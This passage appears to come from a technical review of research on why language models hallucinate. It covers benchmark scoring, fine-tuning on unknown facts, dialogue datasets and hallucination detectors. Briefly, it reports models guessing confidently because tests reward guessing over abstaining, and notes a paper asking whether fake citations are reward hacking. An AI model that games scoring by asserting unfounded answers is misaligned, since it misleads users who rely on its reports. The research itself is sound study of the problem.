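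An earlier theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theorem's basic bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training data are large enough, which might suggest that more data could prevent hallucination. Kalai and Vempala avoided this by adding an assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are. The newer theorem assumes random answers from the start, and its correction for chance shrinks as N grows. Simulations also support the link between rare facts and errors. Miao and Kearns, cited in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, varied how much of the simulated training data was new, and the hallucination rate changed as the earlier theory predicted.

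A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy, because the theorem gives only a minimum error rate. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages and in other people's reference lists, and models still often invent references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the work, that a poor model could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

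This probably also explains several of the 2020 errors better than the singleton rate does. Presley's death and Cobain's birthplace are well known, but the GPT-2 models that got them wrong had only 345 million parameters.

### Rare facts and errors despite knowledge

Today's largest models store far more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, without web access, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as "encoded" if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, either alone or followed by a question. They counted it as "known" only if the model usually answered four separate questions correctly. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at that club.

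In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When they could write out their reasoning before answering, that share fell to 11% to 12%.

Earlier studies, including one by Kandpal and colleagues in 2023, found that models struggle with rare facts, and researchers usually attributed this to limited capacity. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Page views only approximate how often a fact appears in the training data,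 which the developers do not publish. Facts on Wikipedia are less obscure than a birthday in one obituary, so the high encoding rates don't conflict with the singleton argument. They do mean that many errors on moderately rare facts have a different cause.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found such errors even on questions that a model had just answered correctly. The researchers tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two collections of trivia and search questions, keeping only the questions that each model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions with different surrounding text, such as an instruction to be truthful or a request from a hesitant user, and the models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of them wrong. Llama 3.1, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox"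 after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

Six correct answers don't prove that a model will always answer a question correctly. A model that is right 95% of the time would get six independent attempts right about 74% of the time, so some of these errors may be ordinary variation. But 9% to 43% of the errors on realistic prompts came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. These high-certainty errors also recurred across different prompts more often than chance would predict, and having the model abstain when its certainty is low won't prevent them.

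### Tests that reward guessing

The singleton theorem applies to models after pre-training, and the assistants people use have had further training. A developer could in principle avoid all factual errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a system would make no errors, though it would be badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

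Kalai and colleagues attribute assistants' continued guessing to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Even a random birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten widely used tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

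A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still earns zero, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point when t = 0.5 and 9 points when t = 0.9. For t = 0.75, the 2025 paper incorrectly gives a penalty of 2, and the 2026 version gives the correct value of 3.

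In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested how a method for reducing errors affects a model's score. They gave four leading models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The table shows the results with and without this check. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

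| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but with it all four models would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

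The experiment shows that abstaining lowers a model's accuracy score. It doesn't show that this led developers to choose models that guess, although Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores influence decisions throughout development. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the research, Vempala also blames post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate the two empirically. The paper presents its experiments on invented references as a complement to their argument, not a correction.

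An assistant with web search can look up a birthday that was missing from its training data, though some birthdays are not online. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces errors, but argue that the scoring rule still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer. They also concede that stating a penalty in every question is artificial, because users rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers.

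## What fine-tuning data teach a model to assert

A pre-trained model guesses when it lacks a fact, and the conversations developers fine-tune it on affect how often it guesses. Researchers had mostly tried to reduce unsupported statements by improving the models. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, instead checked the human replies that the models learned from.

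They examined the same three datasets that Zhao and colleagues had used in 2020: *Wizard of Wikipedia*, CMU Document Grounded Conversations and Topical-Chat. Two linguists read 200 randomly chosen training replies from each dataset, together with the passage the speaker had in front of them. They gave each reply one of five labels, adapted from *BEGIN*:

- Entailment: the passage supports everything in the reply.
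- Hallucination: the passage does not support what the reply says.
- Partial hallucination: the passage supports only part of the reply.
- Generic: the reply is vague and states no facts, such as "Sounds good".
- Uncooperative: the passage supports the reply, but the reply is misleading or does not fit the conversation.

As in *BEGIN*, a statement the passage doesn't support counts as a hallucination even if it is true. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences also count unless they come from the passage, so "I love the Eiffel Tower" would be a hallucination.

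The results, in percent of human replies, were:

| Dataset | Fully unsupported | Partly unsupported | Unsupported in total | Supported | Uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| CMU Document Grounded Conversations | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| Topical-Chat | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |

The linguists agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 on *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Crowd workers then labelled 4,000 more replies from that dataset, with a kappa of 0.75, and found 74.4% of them fully or partly unsupported. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 62.0% and 74.4%, so the crowd workers probably applied the labels more strictly.

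The annotators also recorded what each reply was doing, such as asking a question or giving information. Most of the unsupported content was personal disclosure (opinions, feelings and experiences) rather than falsehood. Its share was 50.9% in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 56.2% in the CMU conversations and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. The speakers also often added facts of their own, and the annotators did not check whether these were true.

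### Models that depart from the passage more than people do

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on each dataset, with the passages included in the input. The first was GPT-2. The second, DoHA, processes the passage and the conversation with separate attention mechanisms. The third, CTRL, is a GPT-2 with added control tokens that steer it towards objective, supported replies. The same two linguists labelled 200 replies from each model on each dataset. The next table shows the percentage that were fully or partly unsupported:

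| Who wrote the replies | *Wizard of Wikipedia* | CMU conversations | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2's replies were unsupported 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the human replies. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, people had usually combined something from the passage with something of their own, and only 19.7% of their replies were fully unsupported. The figure for GPT-2 was 66.0%, so it often made no use of the passage in its input.

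The evidence for the other two models is weaker. With samples of 200, DoHA's increases on *Wizard of Wikipedia* and the CMU conversations could be due to chance. CTRL's replies on the CMU conversations and Topical-Chat were unsupported about as often as human replies. CTRL did much better than people on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, but 42.0% of its replies there were uncooperative, mostly because they copied large parts of the passage without adapting them to the conversation.

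These rates measure how often models make unsupported statements, so a model with a lower rate could still make more factual errors. GPT-2 and DoHA mainly produced more personal disclosure, which nobody can check with a search engine. CTRL's training discouraged pronouns such as "I", and its unsupported replies mostly contained factual claims instead.

Dziri and colleagues suggested several reasons why models might produce more unsupported content than their training data contain. A model that has generated an unsupported word may build on it. Random sampling can select a word other than the most probable one. Patterns learned in pre-training on internet text may also persist. They left measuring the contribution of each to later work.

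### Rewriting the wizard's replies

If the training replies are part of the problem, correcting them should help. Later in 2022, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, in *FAITHDIAL*, described a dataset for which they had paid crowd workers to rewrite replies from *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The workers replaced whatever the passage did not support with something it did, in their own words. When the passage did not answer the other speaker's question, the new reply had to admit ignorance and offer something relevant from the passage. The dataset also treated the wizard, the speaker who could see the passage, as a bot without hobbies or a home town.

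In one conversation about surfing, the passage stated that suitable waves occur mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers. In the original reply, the worker playing the wizard mentioned a hidden cove nearby and said that such waves are found primarily in the Pacific. The cove is a personal remark, but the Pacific is a detail the worker added to a sentence from Wikipedia, and a model fine-tuned on this reply learns to add such details too. The rewritten reply drops both and mentions the standing waves in lakes and rivers.

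Ten trained workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies in 5,649 conversations. They also edited 28.1% of the other speaker's turns, which no longer made sense after the changes. Three new workers judged 500 of the edited replies and found that the passages supported 94.4% of them, compared with 20.9% of the original wizard replies.

The researchers then fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on either the original conversations or the rewritten ones in FaithDial, which is about a third as large. Human raters judged 200 replies from each version of the model and found 55.8% unsupported after training on the original conversations and 23.2% after training on FaithDial.

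An automatic classifier measured a much larger improvement, from 46.5% to 4.3%. Dziri and colleagues had trained this classifier to distinguish original unsupported replies from supported ones, most of which were rewritten. It may therefore partly detect the rewriting style, so the human ratings are more trustworthy.

Training on FaithDial also reduced unsupported replies on the other two datasets, although FaithDial contains none of their conversations. On Topical-Chat, human raters found 71.4% of replies unsupported when T5 had trained on Topical-Chat itself and 41.0% when it had trained on FaithDial. On the CMU conversations, the figures were 68.4% and 48.4%. However, the versions trained on FaithDial were somewhat less cooperative on both datasets.

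Models also learned to admit ignorance. In a sample of rewritten conversations, half of the replies admitting ignorance responded to objective questions about the topic, and the rest to questions about personal matters or opinions. The researchers also gave two models 200 questions that could not be answered from the passages provided. A T5 model trained on FaithDial handled 83.2% of them properly, compared with 33.3% for one trained on the original data. The two models were also trained using different methods, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

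### Training on facts the model does not know

FaithDial makes the replies consistent with the passages, but a model without a passage must rely on its weights. If a training reply gives a birthplace that the model never learned, fine-tuning trains the model to state a fact it has no basis for. Several researchers had suspected that this teaches models to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

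The study used short questions instead of conversations because the answers are easier to check. The questions came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered facts such as a person's birthplace or the capital of a district. The model had to answer without consulting any documents.

First, the researchers had to find out which answers the model already knew. For each question, they made ten prompts, each of which began with four other questions of the same kind and their answers. For each prompt, they collected one "greedy" answer, for which the software always selects the most probable token, and 16 answers with some randomness. This gave 10 greedy and 160 random answers per question, which they compared with the correct one to assign a category:

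| Category | Correct greedy answers | Correct random answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all 10 | any number | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | 1 to 9 | any number | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | none | at least 1 | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | none | none | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

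The share of unknown facts varied greatly with the kind of detail. About 53% of the birthplaces were unknown and only 5% were highly known. For questions about which country something is in, 5% were unknown and 56% were highly known.

Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs each and varied the share of unknown facts from 0% to 100%. The people, places and other entities in the test questions did not appear in the fine-tuning sets, so learning a new fact could not directly help the model answer a test question. If one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, it was mostly failing on facts it had known after pre-training. The researchers call these factual errors hallucinations.

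The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Stopping at this peak is called early stopping. The researchers also continued training to 50 passes, by which point the model had learned every training answer. They call this convergence.

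Accuracy fell as the model learned the unknown facts. Combining results from all the fine-tuning sets after each pass, the researchers fitted this equation:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, divided by the size of the fine-tuning set. U is the same fraction for unknown facts. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). In a set where half the facts are unknown, U can rise from 0 to 0.5, which lowers the predicted accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The actual accuracy with that set fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% at convergence.

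The researchers also tested whether unknown facts are harmful in themselves or only take the place of useful ones, by removing them from each training set without replacing them. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. At convergence, the models trained without the unknown facts were more accurate, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. So the unknown facts did little damage until the model learned them.

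The damage also spread to seven kinds of questions that the fine-tuning data did not include, such as who founded an organisation. The fitted equation for these was 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U, with an R² of 0.95. The effect is less than half as large, but it suggests that the model learned a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for.

The contrast is clearest when each fine-tuning set contains only one category. The table gives test accuracy in percent, first on all test questions and then only on those that were highly known before fine-tuning:

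| Fine-tuned on | All questions, early stopping | All questions, convergence | Highly known, early stopping | Highly known, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known facts | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known facts | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown facts | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes through unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered them all correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning. The experiment does not show whether the training erased these facts or only made the model worse at retrieving them. Training on facts the model sometimes got wrong worked best, because it improved the model's answers to similar questions without harming the rest.

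In the result most relevant to dialogue models, Gekhman and colleagues took the training set with half known and half unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it got 36% of the test questions right and 22% wrong, and left 41% unanswered. The model trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong, so the change lost some correct answers but removed more than half of the wrong ones. Longer training had reduced accuracy with the original answers, but with the new ones, accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8%.

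These results come from one model answering short questions. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the same four categories to two open models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, and fine-tuned each model only on "maybe known" facts. Afterward, 9% of Qwen2's highly known facts had dropped to weakly known or unknown, compared with 1% of Llama 3's. Some facts change category by chance whenever researchers repeat the sampling, but the results suggest that even well-chosen fine-tuning data can make a model lose some of its knowledge. The researchers therefore mixed highly known facts back into a second round of training.

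### When a whole type of fact is new

Real fine-tuning data rarely consist entirely of unknown facts, but a dataset could easily contain mostly familiar facts and one kind of detail, such as birth years, that the model has hardly ever learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studies this case.

They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. To control what the model knew, they further pre-trained it on biographies of 2,000 of them. They used 1,000 of those 2,000 for fine-tuning questions about known facts and kept the other 1,000 for testing. The last 1,000 people, whom the model had never encountered, supplied the unknown facts.

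In the baseline, all fine-tuning questions concerned known people. The researchers then replaced every question of one type, such as birth years, with questions about unknown people and left the other three types alone. On average, their main model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, lost more than half its accuracy on the affected type, even though the biographies it had trained on contained all the test people's details.

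Larger models also lost accuracy. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters fell from 87.0% to 15.7% on birth years. Across the four types, it lost 81% of its baseline accuracy on the affected type, and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 74%. Both lost less than 3% on the other three types, which still had known facts in the training data. On real questions from Wikidata, they lost 13% and 10%, respectively.

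Dang and colleagues also replaced only 5% to 80% of the facts of one type with unknown ones, and either kept or deleted the remaining known facts of that type. Accuracy was consistently lower when they deleted them, even though the number of unknown facts was the same. A small group of unknown birth years can therefore do serious damage if the training data contain no known birth years. This adds to Gekhman and colleagues' result, which related accuracy to the overall share of unknown facts. It is also a problem for developers who try to filter out unknown facts, since the few they miss may be the only facts of some type left in the data.

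To explain the errors, the researchers measured attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In a question such as "When was Darreus Hsiao born?", only the name identifies the person. As the share of unknown facts in training rose, the models attended less to the name when they began their answer, and accuracy fell. A model that gives more weight to "When was … born?" than to the name will still produce a year, but that year will often be someone else's birth year or a guess.

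Zucchet and colleagues concluded instead that new facts mainly corrupt those stored in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. When they fine-tuned small models on facts about new people, attention patterns barely changed. They also reproduced the main effects in a simple network that had no attention.

The timing also differs. Zucchet and colleagues saw accuracy on the original people collapse within a few hundred training steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. In the PaLM 2-S experiment, most of the damage came later, as the model learned the unknown facts. Zucchet and colleagues' small models had trained only on invented biographies, which may have made their knowledge more fragile. It is not yet clear which explanation applies to large assistants, and both could be partly right.

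### Ending with familiar facts

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called KnownPatch, which places a small number of facts the model already knows at the end of fine-tuning. A developer needs to find only some facts that the model certainly knows, which is far easier than finding every fact it doesn't know.

They tested it in a worst case, in which all the training questions before the patch were about unknown people. The patch made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. For comparison, they trained one model on a similar mix in random order and another only on known facts.

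With a 5% patch, the model recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy on questions about the invented people. With 20%, it came very close to the model trained only on known facts. On real questions from Wikidata, the patched model nearly matched that model with 5% and did better than it with 20%. When the patch left out one of the four types of fact, accuracy still improved, including on the missing type. Attention to the person's name recovered at the same time.

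Mixing in familiar material worked less well for Zucchet and colleagues, who replayed biographies of the original people throughout fine-tuning. This reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial collapse. The order of the examples may therefore matter as much as their number. A developer who wants the model to learn the new facts would also have to check that it can still recall them after the patch.

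### What wizard replies teach without their passages

These experiments suggest an explanation for the errors of the 2020 models, though none of the experiments tested it. A wizard who mentioned the year a band formed had often just read it, but GPT-2 was trained to produce the same reply without the passage. Such a reply trained GPT-2 to use facts stored in its weights if the year was already among them, but otherwise to state a year it had not learned.

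Removing the passages also changes which replies make good training examples. In the audit of the three datasets, a reply that repeated a year from the passage counted as supported, while "I love that band" counted as a hallucination. But without the passage, the reply with the year can teach the model to guess dates, which the opinion can't do.

The 2020 results fit this explanation, because fine-tuning made DialoGPT make factual claims far more often, with no clear change in their accuracy. The "I don't know" experiment also supports it, because changing only the answers to unknown questions made the model guess much less often.

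However, PaLM 2-S lost most of its accuracy only after long training, and the 2020 models may have stopped training well before that point. The inference is therefore more convincing about how readily the models state details than about whether they lost facts they had stored. Training on any replies full of details, even details the model knows, might have had the same effect.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would turn the specific details in the wizards' replies into questions and use repeated sampling to find out which ones the model knows. They would then fine-tune copies of the model, without passages, on three sets of replies:

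- replies whose details the model knows;
- replies whose details it does not know;
- the replies from the second set, rewritten to admit ignorance instead of giving the unknown details.

The sets should be the same size, and the first two should contain the same number and kinds of details, because models are unable to give birthplaces correctly far more often than countries. Each copy would then reply in new conversations that call for details the original model could not give correctly. Annotators with a search engine would count how many details each copy stated and how many were false.

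If the inference is right, the second copy will produce more false details than the first, and the third will produce the fewest. If the first two produce equally many, fine-tuning a model to give details is enough to cause the errors, whether or not it had already learned the details in its fine-tuning data. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would be a further check. The larger model would have already learned more of the details in the wizards' replies, so fine-tuning it on all the replies without passages should cause fewer errors.

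## "Rome was built in 1776": crowd workers and trained annotators

Zhao and colleagues' annotators gave both friendly remarks and wrong dates a zero for correctness. Santhanam and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, removed such remarks before anyone judged the facts. They used crowd workers for one set of replies and internal annotators for another, and the internal annotators agreed with each other far more than the crowd workers did.

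The annotators in *Rome was built in 1776* compared each reply only with a supplied passage and did not have to find evidence of their own. Their task was therefore narrower than the test of truth the title suggests.

### Filtering replies before judging them

The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on *Wizard of Wikipedia* and included a passage in the input. For each of 100 conversations from the test set, they generated 36 replies, one for every combination of the four model sizes, three sources of passages and three decoding methods, or 3,600 replies in total. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each reply.

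In the first stage, the workers saw the conversation and the reply but not the passage. They rated from 1 to 5 how relevant the reply was to the conversation and how much it needed checking. The researchers dropped every reply that scored below 3 on either scale, which removed opinions such as "I like poutine and chili cheese fries too."

Of the 3,600 replies, 2,781 were appropriate, and 1,869 of those were checkable. About a third of the appropriate replies contained nothing to verify.

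In the second stage, the workers also saw the passage and answered two questions:

- Is the reply accurate with regard to the passage? They could answer no (0), partly (0.5) or completely (1), and the researchers averaged the three scores.
- Does the reply make up information beyond what the conversation and the passage provide? This was a yes-or-no question, and the majority decided. The researchers call such additions hallucinations.

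The two questions overlap confusingly. The researchers label their example reply about Novak Djokovic's top-ten ranking as both consistent and hallucinated, because it adds to the passage without contradicting it. Elsewhere, they define hallucinated replies as not consistent with the passage. A careful worker could have given the Djokovic reply any of the three consistency scores.

### Passages, model size and decoding

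The first and best source was the sentence the human wizard clicked on. The second was a nearest-neighbour search, which picked the Wikipedia sentence closest in meaning to the conversation. The third was Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), a neural system that searched 21 million passages using only the last turn of the conversation.

The table averages the published results over the three decoding methods. Each cell gives the consistency score, from 0 to 1, and the share of replies with added information:

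| Passage | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard's sentence | 0.80 / 19.5% | 0.82 / 14.6% | 0.84 / 13.1% | 0.85 / 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 / 26.4% | 0.75 / 19.2% | 0.72 / 24.6% | 0.74 / 24.2% |
| DPR | 0.62 / 37.6% | 0.64 / 30.9% | 0.70 / 26.5% | 0.67 / 26.8% |

The passage affected consistency much more than model size did. Replacing the wizard's sentence with a DPR passage lowered the average consistency score by 0.17, while going from the smallest model to the largest raised it by only 0.04. Santhanam and colleagues report that larger models were more consistent, but consistency rose steadily with size only with the wizard's sentence.

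The decoding method, which selects tokens using the model's probabilities, made little difference overall. Beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial replies at each step, averaged 0.73. Nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, averaged 0.75. Delayed beam search, which samples the first five tokens and then switches to beam search, averaged 0.72. An earlier study had found delayed beam search best for longer documents, but here it did well mainly with DPR passages and the larger models.

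Individual results are uncertain because each combination had only about 52 replies left after the filter. The lowest rate of added information with DPR, 18.2%, comes from six replies out of 33.

The filter also makes the comparison between passages less direct. About 65% of the replies based on the wizard's sentence reached the second stage, compared with 51% for the nearest-neighbour search and 40% for DPR. The DPR scores therefore leave out many of the replies that an irrelevant passage had spoiled. True facts that a model added from its weights also counted as made up, so DPR's lower scores don't measure how much less often its replies were true.

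### Why the internal annotators agreed more

The crowd workers barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for consistency and 0.21 for added information. The researchers therefore built a second, smaller dataset with three internal annotators:

| | Crowd workers | Internal annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Replies generated | 3,600 | 1,000 |
| Models | four sizes of GPT-2 | smallest GPT-2 |
| Passages | three sources | wizard's sentence |
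| Decoding | three methods | nucleus sampling |
| Replies in second stage | 1,869 | 584 |
| Alpha, consistency | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Alpha, added information | 0.21 | 0.86 |

The improvement may not be due entirely to the annotators, because they also judged a different set of replies. These all came from one model that had received the correct passage, and a reply is easier to compare with a passage on the same subject than with an irrelevant one. A fairer comparison would use the crowd workers' alpha on replies from the same model, passage source and decoding method, which the researchers do not report.

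The two groups can be compared at the first stage. With the same settings, 58 of the crowd workers' 100 replies passed the filter, as did 58.4% of the internal annotators' replies. The groups were about equally strict at this stage, though they may have kept different kinds of replies.

Later research suggests that the choice of annotators does make a large difference. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had crowd workers with minimal qualifications judge 400 texts against their sources. Some of the texts were dialogue replies from the *BEGIN* collection. The workers' kappa was 0.07. Two of the researchers labelled 222 texts on which language models had disagreed with the original labels, and these were probably harder than average. Their kappa was 0.49 and rose to 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements. On such texts, the crowd workers' kappa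 was about zero.

Difficulty matters too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers disagreed more about ambiguous texts than about clear ones. Both explanations probably contribute to the gap in the Amazon study, but its design can't separate them.

Choosing annotators for their agreement may not make the labels more accurate. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes how to select Mechanical Turk workers who agree with each other when they judge summaries, but these workers were no more correct than workers chosen by a statistical filter. Published labels can also be wrong. Nahum and colleagues concluded that 21% of the original labels in their *BEGIN* sample were errors.

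### Conv-FEVER: making false examples automatically

Human labels are expensive, so Santhanam and colleagues also built a detector to check replies against passages. It needed many labelled examples, and no suitable set of conversations existed. They created one, Conv-FEVER, by treating 68,957 human replies from *Wizard of Wikipedia* as consistent and altering them or their inputs to produce 318,937 inconsistent examples:

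- Entity swapping (73,178 examples) replaces a name, date or number that the reply shares with the passage or the conversation. In one example, both the reply and the passage give 1995 as the year when restrictions on commercial internet traffic ended. The program changes the year in the passage to 1971 and leaves the reply alone.
- Negation (107,845 examples) adds "not" or "n't" to the reply or the passage. "The restrictions were lifted" becomes "the restrictions weren't lifted".
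- Random pairing (137,914 examples) combines a reply with a passage from another conversation, or a passage with another conversation's reply.

A detector trained on these examples can learn whether a reply matches a passage, but not whether 1995 is the right year.

The methods come from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), which introduced FactCC, a detector for errors in summaries. In one example, the program replaces the football coach Guy Luzon with another entity from the article, producing "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A detector could learn to reject such a phrase because it sounds odd, without comparing it with the article.

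Santhanam and colleagues also assumed that wizards' replies agree with their passages, and used them as consistent examples. Dziri and colleagues later audited such replies and found unsupported content in most of them. A detector trained on these examples learns to accept content that the passage doesn't support.

Some of the entity swaps may also have been useless, because the detector's input included the passage and the reply but not the conversation. If a swap changed only the conversation, the detector received an unaltered pair labeled "inconsistent".

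### A detector that accepted almost everything

The detector was BERT, a language model from Google suited to classifying text. The researchers first trained it on FEVER, a collection of written claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and then on Conv-FEVER. They tested it on the 584 replies that the internal annotators had judged.

It accepted 99.8% of the consistent replies but caught only 4.6% of the inconsistent ones. When it did flag a reply, it was right 85.7% of the time.

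These percentages don't fit the 82 inconsistent replies reported in the text. The simplest fraction that gives 85.7% is six out of seven. If six correct flags are 4.6% of all inconsistent replies, there must be about 130 such replies. Six out of 82 would be 7.3%. The figures for all six detectors in the results table fit 129 inconsistent and 455 consistent replies, but the text gives 82 and 502. Both pairs add up to 584.

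The cut-off may explain the difference. According to the text, an average score of at least 0.5 counts as consistent. If the evaluation instead required more than 0.5, replies that scored exactly 0.5 would count as inconsistent. The paper does not mention the discrepancy.

The next table compares the detector with two others from the study and with a rule that accepts every reply. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was trained here on FEVER and VitaminC, another collection of claims. F1 combines the share of consistent replies that a method accepts with the share of its accepted replies that are consistent. The last column averages the first two, so each class counts equally.

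| Method | Consistent replies accepted | Inconsistent replies caught | F1, consistent | Average of both shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-FEVER detector | 99.8% | 4.6% | 88.0% | 52% |
| FactCC | 73.0% | 41.1% | 77.0% | 57% |
| ALBERT | 53.4% | 85.2% | 67.8% | 69% |
| Accept every reply | 100% | 0% | 87.6% | 50% |

With an F1 of 88.0%, the detector does little better than a rule that labels every reply consistent, and possibly worse. On the table's counts, the detector classified 460 replies correctly and the rule would get 455 right. On the counts in the text, the rule's F1 would be 92.4%, higher than the detector's. Santhanam and colleagues write that models trained on Conv-FEVER perform reasonably well at detecting inconsistent replies, but the detector caught only six of 129, which does not support this claim.

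ALBERT caught far more errors but wrongly rejected almost half of the consistent replies. When it answered "not enough info", the researchers counted the reply as inconsistent. It gave that answer for a reply that repeated a passage about how people serve pecan pie, apparently because the speaker had added that they loved it.

One error the Conv-FEVER detector missed is a reply that dates the film "Taxi" to 2005. The passage lists two films with Jimmy Fallon, "Taxi" (2004) and "Fever Pitch" (2005). The entity swaps usually give the reply a name or number that isn't in the passage. Here the wrong year is in the passage, as the date of "Fever Pitch", so a detector that only checks for matching words will accept it.

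The mix of training examples can't easily explain why the detector flagged so few replies. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that trained detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data, and that a detector trained mostly on texts with errors flagged too many texts. About 82% of the Conv-FEVER examples are inconsistent, so one would expect this detector to flag too many as well. More likely, the artificial errors were so easy to recognise that the detector learned to spot signs of tampering, which real GPT-2 replies lack.

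Its results on the crowd workers' replies fit this explanation. Its average F1 for inconsistent replies was about 13% with the wizard's sentence and 35% with DPR passages. Many of the DPR passages had little to do with the conversation, so they resembled random pairs. Part of the increase could also come from DPR replies being inconsistent more often, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

### Artificial errors and real ones

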